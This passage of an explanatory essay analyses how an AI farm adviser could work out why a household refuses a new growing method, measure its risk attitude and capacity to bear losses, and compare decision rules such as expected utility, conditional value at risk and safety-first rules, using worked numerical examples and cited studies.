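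Fertiliser use fell back to its old level the season after the offer, as we would expect if the farmers' problem was timing and not ignorance. They may have run out of money because of something like a relative's illness, not because they were impatient. Blair finds some evidence from Uganda that illness and other family misfortunes reduce how much farmers spend on supplies, though not how many of them buy any. Whether the cause is impatience or misfortune, an adviser can help by bringing up next season's fertiliser at harvest time.

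### Fake supplies and unknown odds

Farmers may also refuse because they doubt that the bag contains what is on the label. The weak fertiliser sold in Vietnam shows that this worry can be reasonable. But in Uganda, Blair found that people who knew about counterfeit products were more likely to buy farm chemicals. Blair takes this as a sign that farmers have ways of spotting or avoiding fakes. It could also be that regular buyers hear more about fakes, so the finding doesn't rule out that distrust deters some farmers from buying. A farmer without a reliable dealer could still sensibly refuse.

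Unknown probabilities can be another reason to refuse. The example household knows how often the old method has a bad year, but it may not know how often the new one would fail. Suppose it has a γ of 2 and thinks the new method is equally likely to fail one year in five or one year in two. It should then plan as if the chance of failure were 35 per cent. This lowers the new method's certainty equivalent from 129 units to 106, below the old method's 117, so the household should refuse. Someone who particularly dislikes unknown odds would be even more reluctant.

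The household could learn more by trying the method on a small plot, but it would need to see three good seasons in a row before it should switch. With records from thirty nearby farms, it could answer the question in an afternoon, and an AI adviser may well have those records.

### Which offers would change the answer

An adviser can separate these reasons by considering what would change the household's mind. The table assumes the household has only one reason for refusing, the insurance is fairly priced and covers losses on the household's own farm, and the loan must be repaid even after a bad year. "Paying at harvest" means buying next season's supplies just after this season's harvest.

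| Reason for refusing | Insurance | Loan | Local yield data | Small trial plot | Paying at harvest | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of ruin | Adopts | Refuses | Refuses, unless bad years are milder than it thought | Tries it | Refuses | What would you have to sell if the harvest failed? |
| Doesn't pay here | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses, and the data agree | Tries it, then stops | Refuses | What did your neighbours harvest with it in a good year? |
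| No credit | Refuses | Adopts | Refuses | Tries it if it can pay for a small amount | Adopts if it has enough left after food | Has a lender turned you down? |
| Putting it off | Agrees but doesn't buy | Adopts if the lender delivers the supplies | Agrees but doesn't buy | Agrees but may not start | Adopts | Did you mean to buy it last season? |
| Distrust of supplies | Adopts if the policy covers fakes | Refuses | Refuses | Tries it to test the dealer | Adopts if it trusts the seller | Whose seed and fertiliser would you trust? |
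| Unknown odds | Adopts | Refuses | Adopts if the data are good | Tries it | Waits | How many years in ten would it fail here? |
| Extra work | Refuses | Adopts if it can hire help | Refuses | Tries it, as a small plot takes little work | Refuses | Who would do the work, and what would they give up? |

Most of these entries are predictions. The Ghanaian trial supports the entry for fear and insurance, and the Kenyan trial supports the entry for procrastination and paying at harvest. Households often have several reasons at once, so a loan alone might not persuade a family that needs both money and protection.

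No single offer distinguishes all the reasons for refusing. A household would accept insurance if it feared ruin or if it didn't know the odds, and only the yield data would distinguish those two reasons. Nearly every household would try a small plot, whatever its reason for refusing the full method. The adviser would therefore learn little about the reason from its agreement, but a trial plot is a good suggestion when the adviser can't work out the reason.

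The questions are about facts and past events because people's stated reasons can be misleading, as the Kenyan farmers' "no money" was. Even factual answers need some checking. Blair cites research showing that some farmers plant hybrid seed believing it is a local variety, and others do the reverse. To find out whether a family has tried hybrid seed, an adviser should ask where they bought their seed and what was on the packet.

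### A conversation with the example household

Suppose the adviser asks the farmer why the family won't use the new method, and he replies that his cousin tried it and had to sell his ox. This sounds like fear of ruin. The cousin may have been hit by a drought while using a method that normally does well, and the farmer doesn't want to take the same chance. But the method may instead do poorly on the local soil, in which case the cousin would have struggled even without a drought.

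The adviser could ask how much the cousin harvested in the good years. If he had about 180 units left after repaying the loan, the method works there and the family is worried about the bad years. The insurance policy described earlier, which costs 11.25 units a year and pays 56.25 in a bad year, would solve the problem.

If the cousin had only 130 units left in good years, the new method would average 116 units, just below the old method's 117. Insurance wouldn't help, because the insured household would have 118.75 units in a good year, compared with 120 under the old method, and 105 in a bad year either way. The adviser should agree with the farmer and stop suggesting the new method, at least until a better seed is available.

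If the cousin used the method only once, in the year he lost the ox, his experience can't show how it does in a good year, so the adviser should look for other farms nearby with similar soil. If it finds none, the household could safely try the method on a ninth of its land. In a good year, that plot would produce about 20 units if the method works as promised and 14 if it does only as well as in the poor-soil case. The old method would have produced 13 on the same plot.

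## Measuring what risk a user will accept and can afford

Suppose the adviser has established that the new method works on the local soil and that the household refuses it because it fears a bad year. The adviser now needs to know how much risk the family is willing to take and how large a loss it could absorb. The loss it could absorb depends mostly on its stored grain, its debts and the number of people it has to feed, which the family can count. Economists and psychologists have had a lot of trouble measuring willingness to take risk, because it is an attitude.

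### Choices between lotteries

Economists usually measure risk attitudes by asking people to choose between gambles. In the best-known test, Holt and Laury (2002, *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*) gave ten such choices to 212 people, mostly students, at three American universities. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first choice, both options have a 10% chance of paying their larger prize. That chance rises by 10 percentage points with each choice until the larger prize is certain.

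Most people start with A and switch to B further down the list. A risk-neutral person chooses the safe option, A, four times and then switches, because in the fifth row A pays $1.80 on average and B pays about $1.98. The later a person switches, the higher their implied relative risk aversion (γ).

| Safe choices | Implied γ | Share of people at these stakes | Share when real prizes were 20 times larger |
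|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Below −0.15 (likes risk) | 8% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | Above 1.37 | 1% | 6% |

This list can't show which method the example household should choose. The household should adopt the new method if its γ is 2 and keep the old one if its γ is 3, but with either value it would make nine safe choices and be put in the same class.

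The implied γ is also on a different scale from the one in the harvest calculations, because it is calculated as if the person owned nothing but the prize. Someone with $10,000 who counted the prize as part of that wealth would need a γ of about 1,000 to choose A in the fifth row. People evidently think about a small gamble separately from the rest of their money. An adviser therefore can't use a γ from a lottery test in a formula where x is everything the household has to live on.

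People choose more cautiously when large prizes are real than when they are imaginary. When Holt and Laury multiplied the real prizes by 20, 50 and 90, the average number of safe choices rose from just over 5 to 6.0, 6.8 and 7.2. When the same large prizes were imaginary, the average stayed at about 5. Of the 93 people who made both real and imaginary choices at the 20-fold level, 44 were more cautious with real money and 7 were less cautious. An app that asks a farmer to choose between imaginary harvests will therefore probably overestimate his willingness to take risks.

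Binswanger (1980), in *Attitudes toward Risk*, offered gambles for real money to 240 farming and labouring households in six Indian villages. People chose from a set of coin tosses. The safest paid 50 rupees whichever side came up, and the riskiest paid nothing or 200. Those in between included one that paid 40 or 120 and another that paid 30 or 150. The stakes varied, and the largest payments exceeded an unskilled labourer's monthly income. Participants kept pictures of the options and had days to discuss them with friends and relatives, as they would with a farming decision. When the safest toss paid 50 rupees, about three-quarters of household heads chose either the 40/120 or the 30/150 toss, and fewer than 8 per cent chose anything more cautious.

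Wealth had little effect on these choices at the higher stakes, but winning earlier tosses led people to choose bolder gambles, sometimes weeks later. Binswanger suggests that farmers would similarly be more reluctant to invest after several droughts, even if they were no poorer. If so, an adviser that asks a family about risk just after a failed harvest will record more caution than if it had asked after two good harvests.

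Binswanger turned to coin tosses because interviews had given unreliable results. Interviewers had asked farmers what certain income would be as good as a risky one, which is a direct way to find a certainty equivalent. This method classed about 61 per cent of farmers as severely or extremely risk averse, far more than the coin tosses did. The answers also depended on the interviewer, as shown when two interviewers who had each covered one village swapped villages.

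| Village | Severely or extremely risk averse, interviewer A | The same farmers, interviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Shirapur | 19 of 33 | 30 of 33 |
| Kalman | 9 of 29 | 23 of 29 |

When the same two interviewers ran the coin tosses, their results didn't differ significantly. Binswanger warns that the two methods may measure different things, because the interviews concerned yearly income and the tosses concerned single sums. But the gap between the two interviewers' results in the interviews is hard to explain that way. An AI adviser also interviews its users, and if its wording nudges them towards caution, it will nudge all of them in the same direction.

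It is unclear how well people's choices in paid lotteries predict what they do with their own farms and savings. Binswanger (1981), in *Attitudes toward risk*, reports that the coin tosses explained part of the variation in farmers' decisions. *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* (2020) reports that, in a representative Dutch sample, lottery-type measures were related to financial choices inside the experiment, and simple measures did better than complicated ones. But none of them was related to the financial, health and job risks that people took in their own lives.

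### Self-ratings and past behaviour

A much simpler method is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, from 0 (completely unwilling) to 10 (completely willing). *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2005) put this question to about 22,000 Germans. Their answers predicted every risky behaviour in the study, including taking part in sports and moving home, while a standard lottery question did not predict them all. Questions about a particular area of life usually predicted behaviour in that area best. The published version of *Individual Risk Attitudes* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2011) reports that people's choices in the researchers' experiment with paid lotteries also confirmed the self-rating as a guide to behaviour.

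Later evidence has made the general question look weaker. In *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026) surveyed 760 people about how often they took various everyday risks. General willingness to take risks added little to predictions of that frequency once the researchers accounted for impulsiveness and excitement-seeking. Questions about health risks and social risks still helped. This result applies more to habits such as smoking than to borrowing for fertiliser, which a family may discuss for weeks, but it is another reason to ask farmers about farming risks rather than risk in general.

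An adviser could also look at what people have done. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, compared self-ratings, reported habits and lottery-type tasks across 358 measures and 579,114 people. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that is not random error. They also estimated how closely the measures agree, where 1 means two measures rank people identically and 0 means they are unrelated.

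| Kind of measure | Reliability | Average agreement with others of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits, such as drinking or smoking | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Lotteries and similar tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 |

These scores are poor by the usual standards, which *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives as 0.8 for repeating a test and 0.5 for agreement between tests of the same thing. Agreement between different kinds of measure was even lower, at about 0.1 or less. A person who calls herself cautious is therefore only slightly more likely than average to make cautious choices between lotteries.

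According to Bagaïni and colleagues, random error explains hardly any of this disagreement, so the measures probably capture different things. Habits depend partly on opportunity. Someone without a car can't drive dangerously, and a farmer who has never borrowed may be cautious or may live a day's walk from the nearest lender.

Clatterbuck and colleagues ask which of these kinds of data an AI should learn from. They think real choices are the most valid evidence of someone's attitude, and that general self-ratings are more reliable than choices between imaginary lotteries. Among other objections to lotteries, they point out that different tests rank people's caution differently. They recommend starting with the 0–10 question, sorting users into five broad classes, and then adjusting for each area of life separately. For example, a travel assistant might send the most cautious class to the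 airport six hours before an international flight and the boldest class one hour before. Later evidence that a user liked tight connections would change the travel advice they got, but not advice about their pension.

The plan is a sensible start, and the 2025 review supports its preference for self-ratings over lotteries. But five classes are too coarse for the example household, whose best choice changes between a γ of 2 and a γ of 3. The adviser also needs to ask about the decision itself. It could describe the harvests from the two methods and ask how frequent bad years would have to be for the family to go back to the old method.

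| Most frequent bad years the household would accept | Implied γ |
|---|---|
| About 11 years in 20 | 0 |
| About 8 in 20 | 1 |
| Between 5 and 6 in 20 | 2 |
| Between 3 and 4 in 20 | 3 |

This question uses harvests the family knows, and it can distinguish attitudes that the standard list can't. The choice is still hypothetical, so the family may underestimate its own caution. The implied γ is right only if falling below 100 units does no special harm.

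### How much to trust one answer

People often change their answers about risk. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a US survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Among the 3,712 households in which the same person replied both times, 41 per cent changed their answer, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

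The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people probably had good reason to change their answers. But the average answer barely changed, and a study with no crisis between its two measurements gave similar results. In the Basel–Berlin study, 109 people in Berlin rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.54. A third of the people changed their rating by at least two points, and one in six by at least three.

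To work out how much weight one answer deserves, Bakshi and colleagues treat it as the person's lasting attitude plus noise, such as a passing mood:

x = t + e

Here x is the answer, t is the attitude and e is the noise. The reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation between people's answers that comes from lasting attitudes. If attitudes stay the same and the noise is unrelated from one occasion to the next, ρ equals the retest correlation, so it is 0.47 in the US survey. The adviser may also know facts such as the person's age, income and wealth. R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts predict, which is 0.21 in the same survey. The best estimate of the attitude is then:

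estimate = m + λ(x − m), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

The term m is the answer that the facts predict, and λ is the fraction of the way the estimate should move from m towards the answer the person gave. If the variation in answers is divided into 100 parts, attitudes account for 47 and noise for 53. The facts predict 21 of the 47, which leaves 79 parts unexplained, 26 of them attitude. The formula sets λ to attitude's share of the unexplained variation, which is 26/79, or 0.33.

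Suppose the scale runs from 1 for no risk to 4 for substantial risk, and a saver's age, income and wealth predict an answer of 2, but she answers 4. With λ at 0.33, the estimate is 2 + 0.33 × 2, or about 2.7, so the adviser should treat her as only slightly bolder than similar people. If some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real, 0.33 is too low. λ would be 0.46 if we instead used 0.57, the six-month correlation when Bakshi and colleagues combined the Berlin and Basel participants.

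Averaging the answers to several questions partly cancels out the noise. If k questions each have reliability ρ and their errors are unrelated, the reliability of the average is kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). The table starts from the US figures.

| Number of questions | Reliability of the average | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

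The first few questions improve the measurement most. Three would let the adviser give nearly twice as much weight to what the person says. Lottery-type tasks have a reliability of 0.25, so it would take about eight of them to match three self-ratings. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* reports that a score built from 39 measures had a test-retest correlation of 0.85 over six months, but 39 tests are too many for a farmer who wants advice about seed.

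The gain is likely to be smaller in practice than in the table. A user who answers three similar questions within a minute brings the same mood and misunderstandings to each, so the errors are correlated. Wording the questions differently and asking them on different days would be better. A farm adviser can do this easily, since the family has months to decide before planting.

The formula also raises an ethical problem, because it moves its estimate of each person towards what similar people say. If young men tend to be bold, it will treat a cautious young man as bolder than he says he is. Bakshi and colleagues point out that this corrects the estimate if a client's answer was noise but overrides the client if his caution is real, and a single answer can't show which. It is therefore better to use λ to decide how many questions to ask than to alter the answer. The extra questions are worth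 asking because language models tend to change their advice a lot when this one answer changes.

### What a refusal does and doesn't reveal

More questions reduce noise, but they don't help if the adviser misreads what a choice means. When the example household refuses the new method, the adviser learns only that this inequality holds:

0.8 × u(180) + 0.2 × [u(60) − H] < 0.8 × u(120) + 0.2 × u(105)

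The function u gives the worth of the grain, and γ determines how quickly u flattens. H is the extra harm of falling below the survival threshold, such as having to sell the ox. Very different households fit the inequality, because a single inequality can't determine both γ and H.

| γ | Extra harm needed to explain the refusal |
|---|---|
| Above about 2.7 | None |
| 2 | A 60-unit year is as bad as a 48-unit year would be without the extra harm |
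| 1 | A 60-unit year is as bad as a 21-unit year would be without the extra harm |

A little extra harm would be enough to make a household with a γ of 2 refuse, and selling an ox would easily do that much harm. Ordinary caution combined with a survival threshold therefore explains the refusal at least as plausibly as unusual caution does.

These explanations lead to different advice about what an insured household should do next, even though a fair insurance policy that lifts a bad year to 105 units makes the new method better under either of them. Suppose an insurer guarantees the household 100 units a year, whatever it plants. One crop would produce 140 units every year. Another has an even chance of leaving the household with 240 units or, after the insurance payment, 100.

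For a household with a γ of 3, the risky crop has a certainty equivalent of about 130 units, so it should plant the steady one. For a household with a γ of 1, the certainty equivalent is about 155, and its fear of falling below 100 units no longer matters, so it should plant the risky one. The second household would lose an average of 30 units a year if it followed an adviser that had recorded it as very cautious.

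The choice between the two crops also makes a good question because the family won't go hungry with either one. The Indian interviews similarly included some questions that put the family's basic food and clothing at risk and others that guaranteed them. Interviewers classed 61 per cent of farmers as severely or extremely risk averse with the first kind of question and 62 per cent with the second. This suggests that the guarantee made little difference, but it is weak evidence because the interviews depended so much on the interviewer.

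Limits on borrowing can also look like a dislike of risk. As Binswanger notes, someone who is risk neutral about lifetime income may still seem risk averse about this year's money if she can't borrow. With a reliable lender, the example household could borrow to cover a 40-unit shortfall and repay the loan from its next good harvest. Without one, it refuses the risk, and an observer who doesn't know it can't borrow will probably attribute the refusal to its risk attitude.

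### Learning attitudes from behaviour

Software that learns from behaviour has the same difficulty. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe imitation learning, in which a system tries to reproduce a person's successful choices, and inverse reinforcement learning, in which it infers the goals that would explain the person's choices. Standard versions of inverse reinforcement learning assume that the person maximises the expected value of some reward. If the system takes grain as the reward, it can't explain why a family would turn down an extra 39 units a year. It might wrongly infer that the family dislikes the new method itself.

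Risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's risk attitude along with their goals. It would fit γ and H to all of the household's past choices together. This works only if those choices involved different odds and different possible losses, with insurance in some years and not in others. A farmer chooses a growing method once or twice a year, so one family might not produce enough data in a lifetime. The adviser could pool data from many families, but it would then be guessing one family's attitude from its neighbours' behaviour.

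Developers often train AI systems on people's comparisons between pairs of results instead. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this method in simple grid worlds and warn that the comparisons may contain no information about risk. Anyone who compares a finished season of 180 units with a finished season of 60 will prefer the 180, however cautious they are. A comparison can reveal an attitude to risk only if it includes the odds, as when someone chooses between the new method, with its four good years in five, and the old one.

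Robo-advisers, which manage investments automatically, have better data because they can observe many decisions. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2022 model by Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou in which a robo-adviser learns a client's risk preferences through repeated interaction. A trading app also records the prices of the shares that a client could have bought instead. But the client may never have looked at those shares, and software that counts them as rejected will infer preferences the client doesn't have. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions, such as how satisfied the client was with a particular trade. A farm adviser could likewise ask after each harvest whether the family would make the same choice again.

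### What the household can afford to lose

Capacity depends on facts, so the adviser can estimate it with a simple sum for a bad year:

margin = harvest + savings + other income − basic needs − debts due

The household can afford a method if the margin is zero or more. For the example household in a bad year, the margin is 5 units with the old method and minus 40 with the new one. (The new method's 60 units are what remains after repaying the loan, so the adviser shouldn't subtract that debt again.)

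| What the adviser needs to know | Question to ask | Effect on the example household |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | What do you eat and buy in a year, item by item? | Sets the threshold at 100 units |
| Savings | How much grain is left just before the harvest? | Each unit left adds one to the margin |
| Debts | What must you pay this year, and what happens if you can't? | A debt of 25 units leaves it 20 short in a bad year, even with the old method |
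| Dependants | Who eats from the store, and might anyone else join you? | If five people share the 100 units equally, a sixth raises the threshold to 120 |
| Timing of income | In which months do money and grain come in? | With 60 units, the store is empty after about seven months |
| Things to sell | What could you sell without harvesting less next year? | The ox doesn't count |
| Help from others | Who helped last time, and did their harvest fail too? | Neighbours' grain doesn't count in a drought |

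The threshold needs the most care, because everything else is measured against it. In Binswanger's study, interviewers asked each household how much of each kind of food and clothing it needed at minimum each year. The totals ranged from 462 to 14,117 rupees, so a single poverty line would have been badly wrong for many families. The household's own estimate can be wrong too. If the example household needs 106 units rather than 100, even the old method leaves it short in a bad year. With a margin this small, the adviser should repeat the calculation with needs 10 per cent higher and tell the family if the answer changes.

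A yearly total can hide a shortage within the year. Suppose the household has 60 units after a bad harvest and a son in the city who will earn enough to buy the other 40 it needs. The margin is zero, so the household looks able to risk the new method. But if his employer pays him only at the end of the year, the family has nothing to eat for nearly five months. It could borrow against his wages, but then the adviser should count the interest too. The adviser should check the margin month by month, at least for the months before the harvest.

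A 30-year-old and a person who retires next year may be equally willing to hold shares, but the one about to retire has only a year of wages left to make up a loss. Ross and Lo (2026) write in *One Size Fits None* that suitable investment advice has to reflect a client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash together.

A user's capacity to bear losses can change faster than their attitude to risk. A good harvest, a wedding or a new debt can change whether they can afford a risk within a season, so the adviser should reassess their finances before every major decision. Some users will also leave out relevant facts. A farmer who wants the loan has a reason not to mention a debt to the moneylender, and asking several questions won't average out this error as it would the effects of a change of mood. The adviser can help by explaining why it is asking, and by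 asking what the family had to pay after the last harvest, which is harder to answer misleadingly than a general question about debt.

### What financial regulators require

Financial advisers in Europe have to consider both a client's willingness to take risk and their capacity to bear it. The EU's MiFID II directive, which has applied since 2018, requires firms to find out a client's risk tolerance and "ability to bear losses". Under its detailed rules, a recommendation has to fit the client's objectives and carry only risks the client can financially bear. A high-risk investment is therefore unsuitable for an eager client with no reserves, and also for a rich client who hates risk. A firm that can't get the information it needs must not make a recommendation. The UK kept the same requirements in its own rulebook when it left the EU.

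The Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest (2019), the main US rule for brokers, requires a broker's recommendation to be in the customer's best interest, judged by a profile that includes risk tolerance, financial situation and needs, time horizon and need for ready cash. The rule doesn't list the ability to bear losses separately, but a broker can find most of the information needed to assess it in the rest of the profile.

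Bakshi and colleagues note that suitability rules also require firms to collect reliable information and check that it is consistent. A single risk question with a retest correlation of 0.47 is hard to call reliable. They propose that firms report how much a recommendation would change if the client answered the question again, but they don't claim that current rules require this.

None of these rules covers advice about crops, though a farm adviser could adopt the European one almost unchanged. Before recommending the loan, the adviser would need evidence that the family accepts the risk of a bad year and could get through one. If the farmer won't say what he owes, the adviser can still describe both methods and their odds but shouldn't recommend borrowing.

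## Turning the estimates into a recommendation

The adviser now has rough estimates of the household's risk aversion, its survival threshold and how often bad years come. To turn them into a recommendation, it needs a decision rule, a method for ranking the options. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules, and these rules don't all favour the same growing method for the example household.

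### Expected value and expected utility

The simplest rule is to maximise expected value, which favours the new method by 156 units to 117. An adviser can apply this rule without knowing anything about the user, which makes it convenient but dangerous. If the new method left the household with no grain in a bad year, it would still average 144 units, and the adviser would still recommend it.

Under expected utility, the adviser compares certainty equivalents (CE). For a household with a relative risk aversion of γ, an option with two possible results has this certainty equivalent:

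CE = (p₁ × x₁^(1−γ) + p₂ × x₂^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

If γ is exactly 1, the formula becomes x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂, which makes the new method worth 144.5 units and the old one 116.8. If γ is 3, the new method is worth 111.6 units and the old one 116.5. The two methods are worth the same when γ is about 2.7.

The USDA Economic Research Service's *Managing Risk in Farming* applies the same formula to an imaginary Farmer Smith, who has a γ of 2. Farming gives him an 80 per cent chance of earning $70,000 and a 20 per cent chance of earning $20,000. A job in town would pay $55,000 for certain. Farming averages $60,000, but its certainty equivalent is $46,667, so he should take the job. According to the guide, such figures look more precise than they are, because nobody can observe a utility curve directly and the estimates usually contain large errors. An adviser that can't tell whether a household's γ is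 2 or 3 shouldn't quote a certainty equivalent with a decimal place.

The answer also depends on what the adviser counts as x. Suppose the household has a γ of 3 and 40 units in store. If x includes the store, the new method is worth about 165 units and the old one 157, so the household should switch. If x were only the harvest, the adviser would recommend the old method. Binswanger found that Indian farmers didn't judge his coin tosses by adding the prize to everything they owned. But the household will eat from its store whatever it plants, so the adviser should include the store.

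Roumasset's deeper objection is that farmers have no practical procedure for maximising expected utility. He quotes the economist Richard Day: "Rational men do not behave according to models that smart men can't solve." This is a better objection to the theory as a description of farmers than as a rule for software, which can compare two growing methods instantly. He also points out that the value of extra grain this year depends on whether the family can borrow, sell or save. This matters more here because it means the utility curve may not flatten smoothly, and the same family could sensibly avoid risk at one level of income and seek it at another.

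### Giving bad results extra weight

Buchak's rule, described earlier, can be written as a formula. For two results, with x₁ the worse and p the probability of the better one, the score is:

u(x₁) + r(p) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁))

The function r turns the probability into a weight. Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate it with a coin flip that wins 200 or loses 100. The average gain is 50, but if r(p) = p², the half chance of the better result counts as only a quarter, and the flip scores −25. A cautious person would turn it down. (Their appendix also says that powers below 1 make a person risk averse. That is backwards, and a developer who followed it would build an adviser that likes gambling.)

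Suppose the household values every unit of grain equally. With r(p) = p², the new method scores 136.8 and the old one 114.6. With r(p) = p⁴, the new method scores 109.2 and the old one 111.1, so the old method is better. The methods tie when the power is about 3.8.

At that power, both methods score about 111, so the household doesn't mind which it uses. But letting a coin decide would score only 98, because the flip gives the 180-unit harvest a 40 per cent chance, which r reduces to a weight of 3 per cent. Most people would find it strange to give up 13 units to avoid tossing a coin between two equally good options.

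Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, propose a rule that avoids this. They attach the extra weight to the results instead of the probabilities, so smaller harvests count for more:

score = Σ p × w(x) × u(x) ÷ Σ p × w(x)

The working example uses a mild weight, w(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + the fourth root of x). If each unit of grain is equally valuable, the new method scores about 152 and the old one 117. With a weight of 1/x, the new method scores 129, which is exactly its certainty equivalent when γ is 2. With 1/x², it scores 97, compared with 116 for the old method. An adviser would find these weights at least as hard to measure as γ.

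Conditional value at risk, a rule from finance, is easier to explain. It is the average result across the worst cases, and the adviser chooses what share of all cases to include. In the worst fifth of years, the household averages 60 units with the new method and 105 with the old. In the worst half, it averages 132 with the new method and 114 with the old. The new method ranks higher once the share exceeds 35 per cent.

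Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, recommend the measure because it reflects how large the losses beyond a cut-off are, and because it suits models built from a limited number of scenarios. But it leaves out every outcome outside the chosen worst share. An adviser that looked only at the worst fifth of years would recommend the old method even if the new one produced 1,000 units in every good year.

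### Safety-first rules

The three classic safety-first rules give the risk of a shortfall priority over the average harvest. In these rules, d is the threshold, Y is the harvest and α is the highest acceptable risk.

- **Roy:** choose the option with the lowest P(Y < d).
- **Telser:** choose the highest average, as long as P(Y < d) is no more than α.
- **Kataoka:** choose the option with the highest guaranteed level g, where P(Y < g) is no more than α.

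With a threshold of 100 units, the old method is better under Roy's rule because its chance of falling short is zero, compared with 20 per cent for the new method. Under Telser's and Kataoka's rules, the old method is better if α is below 20 per cent and the new one if α is 20 per cent or more.

Nobody has a principled way of choosing α, and small changes in it can make a large difference. The USDA Economic Research Service gives an example with three strategies that average $1 million, $500,000 and $200,000, with a 5, 4 and 3 per cent chance of disaster respectively. Under Telser's rule, a farmer who accepts a 5 per cent risk should choose the first strategy, but one who accepts only 3 per cent should choose the last, which averages $800,000 less.

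Roy's and Telser's rules also treat every result below the threshold as equally bad. Suppose the household needs 106 units a year instead of the estimated 100. It then falls short in every bad year with either method, by 1 unit with the old one and by 46 with the new one. Both methods have the same 20 per cent risk of a shortfall, so Roy's rule ranks them equally and no longer gives any reason to choose the more cautious old method.

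Kataoka's rule has a different fault, which is that it can advise against sharing risk. If two neighbours use the new method, have bad years independently and share their harvests equally, each family's chance of falling short drops from 20 to 4 per cent. But with α at 20 per cent, a family's guaranteed level falls from 180 units to 120, so an adviser using this rule would tell them not to share. Conditional value at risk sensibly favours sharing, because it raises a family's average harvest in the worst fifth of years from 60 units to 108.

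Telser's rule has nothing to recommend when every option is too risky, which is common in farming. Roumasset's lexicographic version deals with this by ranking options on two scores, in order:

V = 1 − max(α, P(Y < d)), then E(Y)

V measures safety, but any option with a risk of α or less gets the same score because it is safe enough. The average, E(Y), decides between options that tie. If no option is safe enough, the least risky one is chosen. The second household from earlier needs 100 units. Its old method gives 85 every year, so it always falls short, while the alternative, an even chance of 120 or 40, falls short half the time. If α were 10 per cent, Telser's rule would reject both options, whereas Roumasset's would favour the gamble.

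That answer is defensible, but the same rule can give terrible advice. Suppose α is 10 per cent. One method produces 200 units in most years but 99 in 15 years out of 100. Another produces 101 in most years but nothing in 14 years out of 100. Both risks exceed α, so Roumasset's rule selects the second method, whose risk is one percentage point lower, even though almost any family would choose the first.

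Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, explains what goes wrong when α is fixed. If α is 10 per cent, no increase in the average, however large, can make up for a risk of 11 per cent. This conflicts with the axioms of expected utility. He shows that someone who cares only about the average and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must instead rank options by:

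E(Y) − H × P(Y < d)

H is the extra harm of falling below the threshold. In this form the household can trade risk against the average, and it should refuse the new method if H is more than 195 units, as calculated at the start. Arzac argues that no value of α is right in advance. He suggests finding the best option for each α and then choosing among those options. An adviser could easily show a family a list of them.

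The formula still has a sharp jump at the threshold, where losing one more unit adds the whole penalty H. A better version makes the penalty depend on the size of the shortfall. The new method leaves the household 40 units short one year in five, an average of 8 units a year. If each missing unit does k units of extra harm, the new method scores 156 − 8k and the old one 117, so the household should refuse the new method if k is more than about 4.9. With needs of 106 units, this cutoff would be nearly the same, so the six-unit error would no longer matter much.

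### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Old method | New method | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 117 | 156 | New |
| Expected utility, γ = 1 | 116.8 | 144.5 | New |
| Expected utility, γ = 3 | 116.5 | 111.6 | Old |
| Buchak, r(p) = p² | 114.6 | 136.8 | New |
| Buchak, r(p) = p⁴ | 111.1 | 109.2 | Old |
| Conditional value at risk, worst fifth | 105 | 60 | Old |
| Conditional value at risk, worst half | 114 | 132 | New |
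| Roy, chance of falling short | 0% | 20% | Old |
| Telser or Roumasset, α = 10% | Safe enough | Too risky | Old |
| Telser or Roumasset, α = 20% | Safe enough | Safe enough | New |
| Kataoka, α = 10% | 105 | 60 | Old |
| Kataoka, α = 20% | 120 | 180 | New |

Most of these rules can favour either method, depending on how cautious the developer makes them. A developer who chooses Telser's rule still has to decide whose risk attitude to follow, because somebody has to set α.

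For a household close to its threshold, expected utility with a penalty for shortfalls is probably the best of these rules. It accounts for the size of a shortfall, reflects ordinary caution as well as the fear of ruin, and avoids abrupt changes in the recommendation. A safety-first rule is still useful as a rough check because the family can discuss how often they would run short. With only two options, though, the family must choose between hunger in bad years and a much lower average whichever rule the adviser uses, so the adviser can often do more good by finding a third option.

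### Using the new method on part of the land

As calculated earlier, the household can use the new method on a ninth of its land without risking hunger, which raises its average to 121.3 units. If it uses the new method on a share s of its land, it gets 120 + 60s units in a good year and 105 − 45s in a bad one.

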